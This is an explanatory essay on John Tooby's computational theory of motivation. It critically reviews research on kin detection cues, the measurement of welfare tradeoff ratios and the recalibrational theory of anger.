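# John Tooby's computational theory of motivation: internal regulatory variables and welfare tradeoff ratios

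## What is an internal regulatory variable, and what is the evidence that the mind contains one?

John Tooby (1952–2023) was an American anthropologist who, with the psychologist Leda Cosmides, helped found evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. They worked at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. With Aaron Sell, Debra Lieberman, Daniel Sznycer and others, they developed a theory of motivation to explain why people want what they want and how strongly. They proposed that the brain stores many quantities, which they called internal regulatory variables. Each tracks something that mattered to ancestral reproduction, and evolved programs use them to determine what a person approaches, avoids, helps or fights. The best known is the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives another's welfare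 relative to their own. An early and unusually detailed test of the theory examined a different variable, an estimate of how closely related another person is.

Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues set out the theory in *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation* (2008), starting from two premises. They argue that natural selection is the only natural process that builds functional machinery into organisms, so the mind's mechanisms should have designs that fit adaptive problems: recurring problems whose solution affected ancestral reproduction, such as finding food or avoiding inbreeding. The brain, in their view, is also literally an organ of computation, which takes in information, performs operations on it and uses the output to regulate behavior. A researcher who accepts these premises asks what problem ancestral humans faced and what a program would need to compute to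 solve it, then looks for signs of that computation in living people. Reasoning from the problem produces hypotheses but doesn't confirm them, since general learning might have solved the problem, or it might have gone unsolved.

### Why value has to come from inside

Tooby and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists cannot leave motivation aside without loss, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought they could. Fodor took the function of cognition to be "the fixation of true beliefs" and held that the mechanisms of preference and motivation are separate from those of cognition. They reply, following David Hume, that true beliefs alone do not determine what to do. An encyclopedia contains many true statements but has no motivation. People also cannot perceive value as they perceive shape or distance, because the value of a thing depends on who is valuing it. The same man may attract many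 women and repel his sister, and neither reaction is a mistake. The brain therefore has to compute value.

Fodor could accept Hume's point that beliefs need desires to produce action and still study the two separately. Mechanisms whose factual and evaluative parts make no sense separately would be a problem for his view. Tooby and colleagues offer kin detection as an example, but it is less clear-cut than they suggest, because in their own model one component estimates a fact (whether someone is a sibling) and can get it wrong, while other components turn the estimate into attraction, disgust or a wish to help. The stronger argument is about design. If the theory is right, the cues that the estimating component monitors depend on what the motivational components need from it, so nobody could work out its structure while ignoring them.

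An internal regulatory variable is a stored magnitude that evolved programs compute, update and read in order to regulate behavior. It is only a quantity in a particular place, and it gets its meaning from the programs that read it, so the same high value can produce disgust through one program and generosity through another. This distinguishes it from a belief, which has content that is true or false, and from a desire or goal, which specifies a state of affairs to bring about. Physiology has many uncontroversial examples. The kidneys detect the level of oxygen in the blood, and when it falls too low they release a hormone that speeds the production of red blood cells. Hunger, thirst and breathing depend on similar quantities. The theory's new claim is that social motivation works in the same way, with variables for how dangerous a person would be in a fight, how valuable they would be as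 a partner, and how closely related they are.

### Choosing what to eat

Foraging shows what such a system might look like. Anthropologists who model the choices of living hunter-gatherers use at least four quantities for each food: calories per gram, package size (grams per catch or find), search time, and handling time, which covers capture, cracking, butchering and cooking. A simple way to combine these is to calculate the calories gained per minute spent. In an invented example, a 5-gram nut with 6 calories per gram provides 30 calories. If it takes one minute to find and two to crack, it returns 10 calories a minute. A 1,000-gram melon with 0.3 calories per gram provides 300 calories. If it takes ten minutes to find and five to prepare, it returns 20 calories a minute, so it is the better choice even though the nut has twenty times as many calories per gram.

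Models with all four quantities predict which foods foragers seek and take better than models with calories alone. Tooby and colleagues infer that the brain computes these quantities, or proxies that correlate with them, and stores a separate set for each food, so a !Kung forager has one set for mongongo nuts and another for acacia beetles. This inference is weaker than the predictive result it rests on, because a forager who learned from experience which foods were worth the effort, and stored only one number for each, would make much the same choices. Tooby and colleagues allow that the brain may store a summary judgment that a food isn't worth pursuing. To test whether the brain stores four quantities or one, researchers would have to change a single quantity, for example by handing out better nutcrackers, and see whether choices changed immediately or only after new experience.

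None of this resembles what wanting something feels like. To explain the feeling, Tooby and colleagues borrow an idea from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who described perceived color as a data format. The visual system computes how surfaces reflect light and presents the result as yellow or blue, a form that many other systems can use. Tooby and colleagues suggest that feelings may do the same for regulatory variables. For example, when carbon dioxide builds up relative to oxygen, a person feels suffocation, and the feeling guides movement from second to second until the ratio returns to normal. Different variables need different feelings because they carry different kinds of information, such as the richness of ice cream and the effort of crossing town to buy it. But the brain must also have some common measure of payoff to weigh one against the other. A person can also make this comparison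 in imagination before acting.

Some variables have no feeling of their own. People don't feel their blood oxygen level, and they don't seem to feel a degree of kinship, only the disgust or warmth that it governs. The authors present all this as a suspicion, but it matters for their method. If the intensity of a feeling reflects a stored magnitude, researchers can ask people how disgusted or how willing to help they would be, and treat the answers as rough measures of that magnitude.

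### One quantity for two problems

Biologists measure relatedness by r, the probability above the population average that two individuals share a gene through common descent. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0 for unrelated people. Relatedness matters to the theory for two separate reasons.

The first is helping. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when C < rB, where C is the reproduction the helper loses, B is the reproduction the relative gains, and r is the probability that the relative carries a copy of the same gene. The relative's gain is multiplied by r because each unit of it adds, on average, only r units to the gene's reproduction. For full siblings r is one half, so the gene can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

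Inbreeding is the other reason. Everyone carries some damaged recessive genes, which do no harm in a single copy because the matching chromosome supplies a working version. Suppose a sister carries one. Her brother has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too, and each carrier has a 1/2 chance of passing it on, so a child they have together has a 1/8 chance of inheriting two damaged copies. If each person carries two "lethal equivalents" (sets of such genes that would together prevent reproduction if expressed), children of full siblings lose 2 × 1/8, or 25%, of their expected reproduction. Tooby and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Seemanova that compared children of the same mothers by different fathers. Of the children fathered by their mother's brother or father, 54% died or had a congenital disorder or severe mental handicap, compared with 8.7% of the rest.

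To avoid inbreeding and direct help toward kin, people need to identify their relatives, but they cannot inspect each other's DNA. A child also cannot learn which local cues indicate relatedness without already knowing who the relatives are. According to this argument, natural selection must therefore have built the brain to use cues that were reliable among ancestral hunter-gatherers. In the proposed model, monitoring circuits register these cues, and a kinship estimator converts them into a kinship index for each familiar person. One motivational system uses the index to lower sexual attraction, and another uses it to raise the willingness to help.

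The model includes two cues for identifying siblings. A child who sees their own mother caring for a newborn has excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. The researchers call this cue maternal perinatal association, shortened here to "the maternal cue". Only the older child of a pair can get it, so the younger has to rely on coresidence, the years the two spent in one household while growing up. Hunter-gatherer bands split and re-form, but they tend to split along family lines, so time together would have been a fairly good sign of kinship.

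### The 2007 study

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tested the model in *The architecture of human kin detection* (*Nature*, 2007) with more than 600 participants, most of them around twenty years old. They could not experiment on families, so they compared differences in upbringing with differences in feeling. To measure altruism, they asked 154 people how many favors they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. For a further measure, people ranked 19 acts by moral wrongness, two of which were consensual incest between a brother and sister they did not know. The researchers counted the maternal cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they shared a biological mother.

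Years of coresidence predicted all the measures when the maternal cue was absent, and none of them when it was present:

| Measure | Cases without / with the maternal cue | Correlation with coresidence, cue absent | Correlation with coresidence, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 185 / 102 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 47 / 27 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 114 / 129 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
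| Disgust, rated (men only) | 156 / 90 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The rated measure covers only men because nearly all the women gave the highest possible answer. The effects are moderate, since a correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in altruism. Participants without the maternal cue needed about 14 to 18 years of coresidence to reach the levels of those who had it.

Lieberman and colleagues draw two inferences from the table. First, if each cue fed directly into each motivational system, the effects should add up, and an older child who saw the newborn and then lived with it for 15 years should score higher than one who lived with it for five. The scores did not show this, so they argue that something must combine the cues before they reach motivation, by a rule like "use the maternal cue if there is one, otherwise count the years". Second, helping, disgust and moral judgment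 all show the same unusual pattern. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the mind combines the cues once and stores the result where several systems can read it.

This is good evidence for a combining step and weaker evidence for a single store, since two systems could each apply the same rule separately. The altruism and disgust answers also seem to have come from different groups of people, so the study could not test whether a person who is unusually generous to one sibling, given their history together, is also unusually averse to sex with that sibling. That is the most direct implication of a shared variable. The maternal cue also made little difference to the average level of disgust, with a mean rank of 46.9 out of 50 with the cue and 46.3 without it, so the evidence from disgust depends on the change in the correlations.

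The most quoted result comes from stepsiblings and adoptive siblings. Participants knew that these siblings were not blood relatives, yet coresidence still predicted altruism toward older ones (r = 0.38) and men's disgust (r = 0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the kin detection system overrides belief when the two conflict. The two correlations are weak evidence for such a general claim, since they come from only 22 and 16 sibling pairs, with one-tailed p-values of 0.04 and 0.03. Among younger siblings as a whole, belief about relatedness predicted altruism better than coresidence did when each was controlled for the other (partial correlations of 0.29 and 0.12), while coresidence better predicted the measures of sexual aversion.

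### Helping in other samples

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) repeated the altruism test in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, using six samples: two from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village of about 600 people on the Caribbean island of Dominica. Without the maternal cue, coresidence correlated with altruism at between 0.35 and 0.63 in five of the samples. With the cue, every correlation was slightly negative and none was significant. The pattern was weaker in Argentina (0.19 without the cue, and p = 0.09 for the interaction), perhaps because the researchers there asked only one question about one sibling and the average answer was 8.6 out of 9. Lieberman was a coauthor, and the first Californian sample probably overlaps with the 2007 altruism sample, because the two match in age range,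 mean age and spread. That would leave five new tests.

The half-sibling data are stronger evidence than the correlations. Maternal and paternal half-siblings are equally related to the participant (r = 0.25). Yet participants were as generous to younger maternal half-siblings as to younger full siblings, and no more generous to younger paternal half-siblings than to younger stepsiblings. The maternal cue, seeing one's mother with the newborn, was present for nearly all the maternal half-siblings and none of the paternal ones. Seeing one's father with the newborn had no detectable effect, though some of those comparisons had samples too small to detect a modest effect.

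Researchers outside Tooby's group have found something similar. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2021), in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, used a large population-based sample of Finns and measured contact, emotional closeness and practical help between adult siblings. Relations were good among siblings with the maternal cue, however long they had lived together, and improved with years of coresidence among those without it. Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) surveyed 196 people for *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* and found that closer relatedness went with better relations only among siblings who had not lived together as children. This fits coresidence as a cue, but it also means that siblings who grow up apart learn about their kinship in some other way, whether from relatives or from physical resemblance. Few of the siblings who had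 lived together were paternal half-siblings or stepsiblings, so the survey is only a weak test of whether relatedness stops mattering when siblings share a home.

Only older siblings can have the maternal cue, so the pattern might instead reflect differences in how older and younger siblings behave. To address this, Lieberman and colleagues analyzed older siblings alone and found that the cue still predicted altruism (r = 0.32 across 128 pairs, and 0.22 with coresidence held constant). But only 26 of those pairs lacked the cue, and older participants without it were nearly always describing a stepsibling or a paternal half-sibling, whom they knew to be less closely related. When the researchers added beliefs about kinship to the analysis, the cue remained the only independent predictor. In the larger 2016 data, however, the maternal cue and known relatedness each predicted altruism independently,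 so the kinship estimator, if it exists, is not the only influence on whom people help.

Age gaps could also explain the interaction. The researchers counted coresidence only up to the participant's eighteenth birthday, so for someone who lived with a younger sibling from the sibling's birth, years together are roughly 18 minus the difference in age. A short coresidence therefore means a much younger sibling, who may need more help. That need could weaken the link between coresidence and helping in the maternal-cue group without any special rule for combining cues. Sznycer and colleagues did find more generosity toward much younger siblings, but the interaction remained when they controlled for the age difference and relatedness together. On present evidence, the interaction for helping looks reliable.

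### Sexual aversion and the taboo

The other half of the model has had fewer tests, and the results are more mixed. Sznycer and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment, led by one of them, that recorded young women's facial muscles as they imagined sexual acts with a brother. The longer a woman had lived with an older brother, the stronger her disgust response. In contrast, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016) reports that living with a same-sex sibling, but not with an other-sex sibling, predicted disgust and moral judgment.

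That reversal bears on one of the 2007 paper's main defenses. Long coresidence could simply reflect a stable, traditional or religious upbringing, which would make people disapprove of incest anyway. Lieberman and colleagues replied that moral opposition increased with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex one (r = −0.01, from 30 people), and that no general feature of a family would produce that difference. Their stronger evidence is that coresidence did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general, nor did it predict harsher judgments of wrongs unrelated to incest. Both the 2016 result and the one it contradicts come from small samples, so neither should carry much weight until someone repeats the comparison with a larger one.

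Researchers also disagree about which years count. The Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that living closely together from early childhood produces sexual aversion, and later writers interpreted this as a sensitive period in the first years of life. Lieberman and colleagues favor a running total of coresidence up to adulthood. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found stronger aversion among men who lacked the maternal cue and whose sister was within about three years of their own age, and interpreted this as support for an early period. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that their 2007 data cannot distinguish between the two views, because the age at which coresidence began was strongly correlated with its total length (−0.79 to −0.92).

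The oldest rival explanation is that people feel disgust because their society teaches them the incest taboo. In *Kin Detection*, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's plain account of the research, Tooby's group answers that everyone in a society lives under the same taboo, yet younger siblings who spent less time with an older one feel less disgust. This reply works if the taboo reaches everyone equally, but less well if families teach it more forcefully to children who grow up as brother and sister than to those who meet at twelve.

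The Israeli kibbutzim seemed to offer a way to separate the effect of growing up together from that of being siblings, because unrelated children there ate, bathed and slept in a common house. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher found only 14 marriages within a peer group among 2,769 couples. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reviews the later research on that evidence. A reanalysis put the number of marriages close to what chance would predict, given the other partners available. Shor and a colleague then interviewed 60 people who grew up in the system. More than half recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, almost none recalled aversion, and many said they had held back for fear of damaging the group. Lieberman and a colleague surveyed 49 others and found that men reported less attraction to the women they had lived with longest, as the model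 predicts, but women reported more attraction to the men they had lived with longest.

Shor adds that people reared this way judged sex between a brother and sister far more harshly than sex between classmates, although classmates had spent much more time together. He takes this as evidence for a social script. Tooby's model can explain the difference for older siblings, because the maternal cue distinguishes siblings from classmates. It doesn't explain the difference for younger siblings, who should have had to rely on time spent together and had spent more of it with their classmates.

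## How does a welfare tradeoff ratio weigh another person's interests, and can it be measured?

In Tooby's theory, the kinship index affects helping because it helps set a second variable, the welfare tradeoff ratio (WTR), which is the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare. A person would have a separate WTR for everyone they know. Tooby and colleagues think it guides many small choices, such as how much chocolate to leave for a housemate or how loudly to play music while they work.

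### Two rules from one equation

Tooby and colleagues give one rule for harming and one for helping. If an act would benefit oneself and harm the other person, take it when the benefit to oneself divided by the cost to the other exceeds the WTR. If an act would help the other person at one's own expense, take it when the cost to oneself divided by the benefit to the other is below the WTR. (The chapter prints the second ratio with its inequality sign reversed, but the formula beside it is correct.)

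Both rules follow from the equation that Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, use to define the WTR, which they write as λ:

u = w_self + λ·w_other

Here w_self and w_other are the two people's payoffs, and u is the quantity the decision-maker tries to make as large as possible. Gaining B at a cost of C to the other changes u by B − λC, which is positive when B/C > λ. Paying C to give the other B changes u by λB − C, which is positive when C/B < λ. With a WTR of 0.5, the rules give these results:

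| Choice | Change in u | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 6, other loses 10 | 6 − 5 = +1 | Act |
| Gain 4, other loses 10 | 4 − 5 = −1 | Refrain |
| Pay 4, other gains 10 | −4 + 5 = +1 | Help |
| Pay 6, other gains 10 | −6 + 5 = −1 | Don't help |

Someone with a WTR of 0 will take any gain, however much it harms the other person, and will never give up anything to help them. With a WTR of 1, they count both people's welfare equally. With a negative WTR, they will give up something to make the other person worse off.

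### What sets the weight

If the WTR equals relatedness (r), the helping rule becomes Hamilton's rule, C < rB. The table above also describes how someone should treat a full sibling (r = 0.5) if kinship is the only consideration. The same reasoning applies to harm. A person whose WTR toward kin was 0 would ruin a brother for a trivial gain, and selection would favor genes for a WTR equal to r over genes for such behavior.

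Relatedness sets a minimum WTR, which other factors can raise. For example, a person's WTR toward a sister can be higher if she is also a reliable partner or strong enough to extort concessions. The minimum applies even if she will never return the favor and poses no threat.

Between unrelated people, the theory's main inputs to a WTR are the other person's value as a cooperative partner and their formidability, or ability to inflict harm in a conflict. A person who raises their WTR from 0.5 to 1 gives up every act whose benefit to them is between half and all of what the partner would lose. In return, the partner may cooperate more. The equilibrium WTR is the point where the losses from giving the partner slightly more weight would equal the gains. In an invented example, someone who goes from 0.3 to 0.4 loses 5 units a year and gains 8 in extra help. If they go from 0.5 to 0.6, they lose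 9 and gain 5, so the equilibrium lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. Tooby's group proposes that anger functions to raise another person's WTR toward this level.

To explain how formidability affects the WTR, Tooby and colleagues use the asymmetric war of attrition, a biological model of fights over resources. An animal should fight when the resource's value to it, divided by its value to the rival, exceeds the animal's rate of injury divided by the rival's. This has the same form as the rule for harming, with the ratio of injury rates in place of the WTR, so a high WTR can come from fear without any affection. An animal that would suffer injuries twice as fast as its rival should act as if its WTR were 2, and give way unless the resource is worth more than twice as much to it as to the rival.

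The theory does not yet explain how these inputs combine. Andrew Delton and Theresa Robertson's 2016 review, *How the Mind Makes Welfare Tradeoffs*, and later work by the same group describe the mind as assessing a person on many dimensions and merging the results into one summary variable. But *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that nobody knows how the mind weighs kinship against, say, generosity. The theory can therefore predict that a WTR will rise or fall, but rarely by how much.

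The weight given to another person's welfare should also depend on whether they can observe the choice, because an observer can reward or punish it. When they will never learn of it, selection should favor weighing their welfare only as far as doing so serves the chooser's own evolutionary interests. Tooby and colleagues therefore propose two WTRs for each person. The intrinsic WTR, set partly by kinship, applies when nobody affected can observe the choice. The monitored WTR, which depends on reciprocity and intimidation, applies when the affected person or others who matter can observe it.

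### Are people's tradeoffs consistent?

If people store a precise weight for each person, they should be consistent when choosing between money for themselves and money for that person. Delton and colleagues asked 167 students in California and 131 in Buenos Aires to make 60 hypothetical choices about a close friend and the same 60 about an acquaintance. In one series of ten, the friend could receive $75, and the amount the student could keep instead varied. A student who keeps $49 should also keep $64 and $79, so as the amount falls, a consistent student switches from keeping to giving at most once. Random answering would produce a consistent series 1.1% of the time. The Americans were consistent in 83–88% of series and the Argentines in about 69%, and shuffling the questions made little difference. Among 73 Shuar, who farm and forage in the Ecuadorian Amazon and mostly have little or no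 training in mathematics, the rate was 25–41% on a harder version, where random answering would be consistent 0.05% of the time.

This is weaker evidence for a stored ratio than the percentages suggest, because when the friend's $75 is fixed, anyone who prefers more money to less will switch only once, whatever mental process produces the choice. Comparing the six series is more informative, because the other person's amount ranged from 19 to 75. Students who were generous in one series were generous in the rest (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was between 0.89 and 0.95). That shows stable differences between people, although each person's ratio could still shift with the amount. The average WTR was 0.62 for friends and 0.34 for acquaintances in California, and 0.75 and 0.50 in Buenos Aires.

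### Need and willingness to sacrifice

*The ecological rationality of helping others* (Sznycer, Delton and colleagues, 2019) tested what changes the weight people give a stranger's interests. In the first experiment, 132 students read a short passage supposedly written by a partner, who was in fact invented. In one version, the partner had been ill for most of a school year and couldn't afford extra time to graduate. In the other, the partner was happy and planning to study abroad. Students then chose between various sums for themselves and $19 for the partner, with a 1 in 36 chance that one choice would be paid out. The average WTR was 0.26 for the comfortable partner and 0.60 for the needy one, so students would give up about $5 for the comfortable partner to get $19, and about $11 for the needy one.

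In the second experiment, 156 students also saw ten choices that the partner had supposedly made about them. These implied a WTR of either 0.8 or 0. The amount the partner had to give up varied between conditions, but in both the student received $24 from five of the ten choices. Students would give up about $13 to deliver $21 to a partner who had sacrificed for them, and about $6 for one who had not. Since they had received the same amount either way, they were responding to the partner's willingness to sacrifice.

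Need had a significant effect only when the partner had been unwilling to sacrifice (p = 0.041, versus p = 0.67 in the other condition). Sznycer and colleagues interpret this as a rule that people use the better cue, willingness to sacrifice, when it is available and otherwise fall back on the weaker one, need, much like the rule proposed for identifying siblings. They reason that everyone is in need at some time, so need is a weak sign of whether a stranger would make a good partner, and that a needy person who gives nothing may be unable to give. The evidence for the rule is thin, because the direct test of whether the two effects differed gave p = 0.10.

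A third experiment, with 86 students and only needy partners, tested whether a partner's generosity makes people forget the partner's need. It does not seem to, because students felt almost as much compassion for generous partners (4.22 out of 7) as for ungenerous ones (4.31). The WTRs were 0.66 toward generous partners and 0.43 toward ungenerous ones (p = 0.05).

Sznycer and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the effect of need, which is that a dollar does more good for someone who is short of money. Suppose a student gives both partners' welfare a weight of 0.26 but assumes that a dollar is worth 2.3 times as much to the needy one. The measured ratio for the needy partner would be 0.60, even though the weight itself hadn't changed. Any measure that uses money has this problem when the other person's circumstances change.

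The results also complicate the distinction between intrinsic and monitored WTRs. The researchers told students that nobody would learn what they chose, so the choices should have reflected intrinsic WTRs, with little influence from reciprocity. Yet the partner's record of sacrifice roughly doubled what students would give up. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that ancestral strangers who met were likely to meet again, and that the mind still treats strangers as if they will. This may be right, but it makes the distinction hard to test, because a promise of privacy in a laboratory might not be enough to make people choose according to their intrinsic WTRs. A better test would have the same people make the same choices in public and in private.

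### Estimating someone else's WTR

To use a partner's WTR, a person has to infer it from the partner's behavior. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, tested how well people do this from very little evidence. For each of ten imaginary acquaintances, participants saw two choices and predicted five more. They knew that a computer had generated the choices and that no money was involved.

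Five of the acquaintances were generous both times, each giving up a total of $14 and delivering $125 (or $123 in one case, because of an addition error). Someone who only added up gains and losses would therefore treat them almost alike, but their choices suggested different WTRs. One gave up $29 to give the participant $29, which suggests a WTR of at least 1. Another gave up $5 to deliver $35 and $9 to deliver $90, which someone with a much lower WTR would also do. The five selfish acquaintances differed in the same way. One took $50 instead of giving $29, while another took $1 instead of giving $35.

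Quillien and colleagues compared participants' predictions with those of a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible WTRs and adjusts the probability of each according to how well it explains the observed choices. For the four acquaintances just described, the model estimated WTRs of 1.53, 1.04, 0.36 and −0.49. Its predictions correlated with participants' average predictions at 0.978 in an online sample of 63 and 0.988 in a sample of 67 students.

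Those correlations partly reflect the obvious fact that people are less likely to give when giving costs more. Averaging also hides individual errors, and the typical online participant's predictions correlated with the model at 0.86. The model's estimated WTR still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for whether the acquaintance had been generous or selfish. This is better evidence than the correlations because it shows that people were paying attention to what each choice revealed, as the theory requires.

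### Measuring λ with one response

A single choice between two allocations shows only whether someone's λ is above or below a threshold. If Alice can have $5 for herself or give Bob $10, she should give when her λ toward him is above 0.5 and keep the money when it is below. If she keeps it, her λ could be 0.4, 0 or −1. Qi and colleagues calculate that if λ lies between −2 and 3, it takes 9 such choices to locate it within an interval of 0.5 and 49 to locate it within an interval of 0.1.

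Their alternative, the Lambda Slider, offers a continuous range of allocations. As the participant moves the slider, its position x changes both payoffs:

w_self = 70 − 11.25x²

w_other = 22.5x + 50

with x between −2 and 2. Putting these into the equation for u gives u = 70 − 11.25x² + λ(22.5x + 50). The slope of u is 22.5(λ − x), which is positive to the left of x = λ and negative to the right, so the best position for the participant is x = λ. The design works because the price of helping rises steadily. At any position x, delivering one more unit to the other person costs the participant x units, and the participant should stop where that price equals the weight they give the other's welfare.

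| λ and best position | Payoff to self | Payoff to other |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58.75 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 67.2 | 61.25 |
| 1 | 58.75 | 72.5 |

In the first of three online experiments, Qi and colleagues had participants name ten people, from close family to adversaries, and divide hypothetical payoffs with them. Among the 30 participants analyzed, two Lambda Slider responses about the same person correlated at 0.86. An established measure of social value orientation, an older concept from social psychology that describes how people divide payoffs between themselves and others, had a higher repeat correlation of 0.95, but it uses six responses. The researchers estimate that the average of three Lambda Slider responses would match it. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.87. Average λ ranged from 0.86 for the closest person to −0.86 for the most distant, so participants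 would give up nearly a dollar to take a dollar from an adversary.

Participants might have ignored the payoffs and treated the slider as a scale from mean to nice. In the second experiment, 16 participants used three sliders covering different ranges of λ. Someone who responded to the payoffs would choose a different position on each slider, while someone who used it as a niceness scale would choose the same position on all three. The data strongly suggested that participants responded to the payoffs, although many responses clustered where the two payoffs were equal.

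In the third experiment, 76 participants used the slider for five people they knew and for a named victim of the 2023 Maui wildfires, then made a real decision about how to divide $2 between themselves and a relief fund. On a slider where either person could come out ahead, their λ toward the victim correlated with the donation at 0.45, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in donations. That correlation is close to the 0.42 that an earlier study found between the six-response measure and a standard money-sharing game.

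This experiment also revealed a bias. The average position was 1.04 on a slider where the participant always received more than the other person, and 0.08 on one where the participant always received less. The same people therefore seemed to value others' welfare almost equally with their own or hardly at all, depending on who was ahead. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, and add a term for it:

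u = w_self + λ·w_other − κ|w_self − w_other|

where κ is the strength of the dislike. The best position becomes (λ + κ)/(1 − κ) when the participant is ahead and (λ − κ)/(1 + κ) when they are behind. For instance, someone with λ = 0.4 and κ = 0.2 would choose 0.75 on the first slider and about 0.17 on the second. Researchers can solve the two equations for λ and κ, so an accurate measurement may need at least two responses.

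### Is it a new name for an old measure?

Economists already put a coefficient on other people's payoffs to represent altruism, and psychologists have measured social value orientation for decades. Qi and colleagues think that λ and social value orientation are fundamentally the same and that the difference is mostly historical. Researchers traditionally treated social value orientation as a stable trait, sorted people into categories such as selfish and prosocial, and measured behavior toward an unidentified person.

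Delton and colleagues reply that economists' social preferences are general dispositions toward everyone, or toward broad categories of people, whereas a WTR applies to one person at one moment. They cite the economist Ernst Fehr, who warned against studying social preferences among people who know each other. They add that even if economists allowed a different preference for each person, standard theories would offer little guidance on what determines those preferences, while the WTR hypothesis draws its inputs from evolutionary theories of kinship and reciprocity.

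The objection is correct about the quantity. In the first Lambda Slider experiment, the social value orientation measure also fell as people became more distant, so it can vary with the recipient just as λ does. The theory's new contribution is its account of what raises and lowers the weight, and the evidence for that account is mixed. Sacrifice by a partner raised the weight, as predicted, and students favored friends over acquaintances. But the Shuar had average WTRs of about 0.45 toward siblings, friends and acquaintances alike. Delton and colleagues suggest that high homicide rates make even weak alliances valuable, and that siblings of the same sex compete for mates. Either could be true, but they offered these explanations after seeing the result, and a theory with this many inputs can explain almost any pattern unless researchers measure the inputs beforehand.

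### Does one ratio hold at all stakes?

Both decision rules depend only on a ratio, so they treat giving up $1 to deliver $1 the same as giving up $1,000 to deliver $1,000. But Delton and colleagues cite several studies in which people became more willing to sacrifice for kin, and less willing to sacrifice for non-kin, as the stakes rose. They also doubt that the rules hold at extremes, since most people would refuse to cause a friend's death for almost any gain.

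The stakes probably affect the weight itself. Alternatively, λ could stay the same while sacrifices look more or less generous at high stakes, because money is not welfare and the thousandth dollar is worth less than the first. But this doesn't easily explain why kin and non-kin differ, since the money a person gives up is worth the same to them whoever receives it. Delton and colleagues list the stakes among the things the mind takes into account, and they expect a simple ratio to prove the wrong form. They suggest that the name may eventually have to change to "welfare tradeoff variable". Sznycer and colleagues write of welfare tradeoff "parameters" that serve as inputs to further functions, and Quillien and colleagues note that one parameter is enough for their simple task but not for more complex ones.

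This change would keep the theory's central claim, that the mind computes how much a particular person's welfare matters, but it would make measurements of λ less useful. A researcher could measure a constant λ with small sums and use it to predict whether someone would donate a kidney. If λ varies with the stakes, the researcher also needs to know how it varies, and the theory so far has no equation for this.

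## Is anger a way of bargaining for better treatment?

Tooby's group proposes that anger evolved to make other people give more weight to the angry person's welfare. They call this the recalibrational theory of anger because they use "recalibration" to mean a change in an internal regulatory variable, here the offender's welfare tradeoff ratio (WTR). *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) sets out the theory and tests it in six cultures. According to the theory, people get angry less because of the harm itself than because of what it reveals about the person who caused it.

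### What triggers anger

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's research summary *Anger* gives the example of a friend who ruins your silk scarf. If she used it as a tourniquet to stop her child from bleeding to death, you would feel little or no anger. If she wiped ketchup off her face with it because she was too lazy to reach for a napkin, you would probably be angry, even though the scarf is equally ruined.

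Suppose the owner expects a WTR of 0.5 from her friend, and losing the scarf is a loss of 4 to her. By the rule for harming, the friend's WTR is at most her benefit divided by the owner's loss. Wiping off the ketchup is worth 1 to the friend, so her WTR is at most 0.25. That is less than the owner expects, so she gets angry. Saving the child is worth 24 to the friend, so her WTR could be anything up to 6, and the owner has no evidence that it is below 0.5. The act doesn't show that the friend cares about the owner either, since someone with a WTR of 0 would have done the same.

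This reasoning works only if the friend knew what the scarf was worth, what she would gain, and whose scarf it was. Sell and colleagues use these three conditions to define an intentional offense. An accident can still show how much someone values a person, because people take more care to avoid harming those they value. So can forgetting things about the person, never asking what they want, or showing no interest in their pain. The Center adds that even a favor can cause anger if someone did it only to avoid ending up worse off.

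The expected WTR is the least developed part of the theory. Sell and colleagues describe it as the weight a person feels entitled to, given the history of the relationship and the two people's relative power, but they do not measure it. The theory can therefore predict that anger will rise with the harm to the victim and fall with the offender's benefit, but not whether a particular act will make a particular person angry.

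### What anger does

An angry person can bargain by threatening to help less in the future if the relationship is cooperative, or by threatening harm if it isn't. Sell and colleagues argue that the familiar features of anger fit this purpose. Most unpleasant emotions make people withdraw, but angry people approach the offender and demand an explanation. If they become aggressive, they usually begin with signals and stop if the other person backs down, which makes sense if the aim is to change the offender's behavior rather than to injure them.

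A sincere apology usually ends anger, even without compensation. According to the theory, the apology shows that the offender's WTR has risen, so there is nothing left to bargain for. But an offender could apologize and carry on as before, so this explanation depends on people being able to judge sincerity. Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, add that people's choice between punishing an offender and seeking reconciliation should depend on how valuable the offender is likely to be to them in future.

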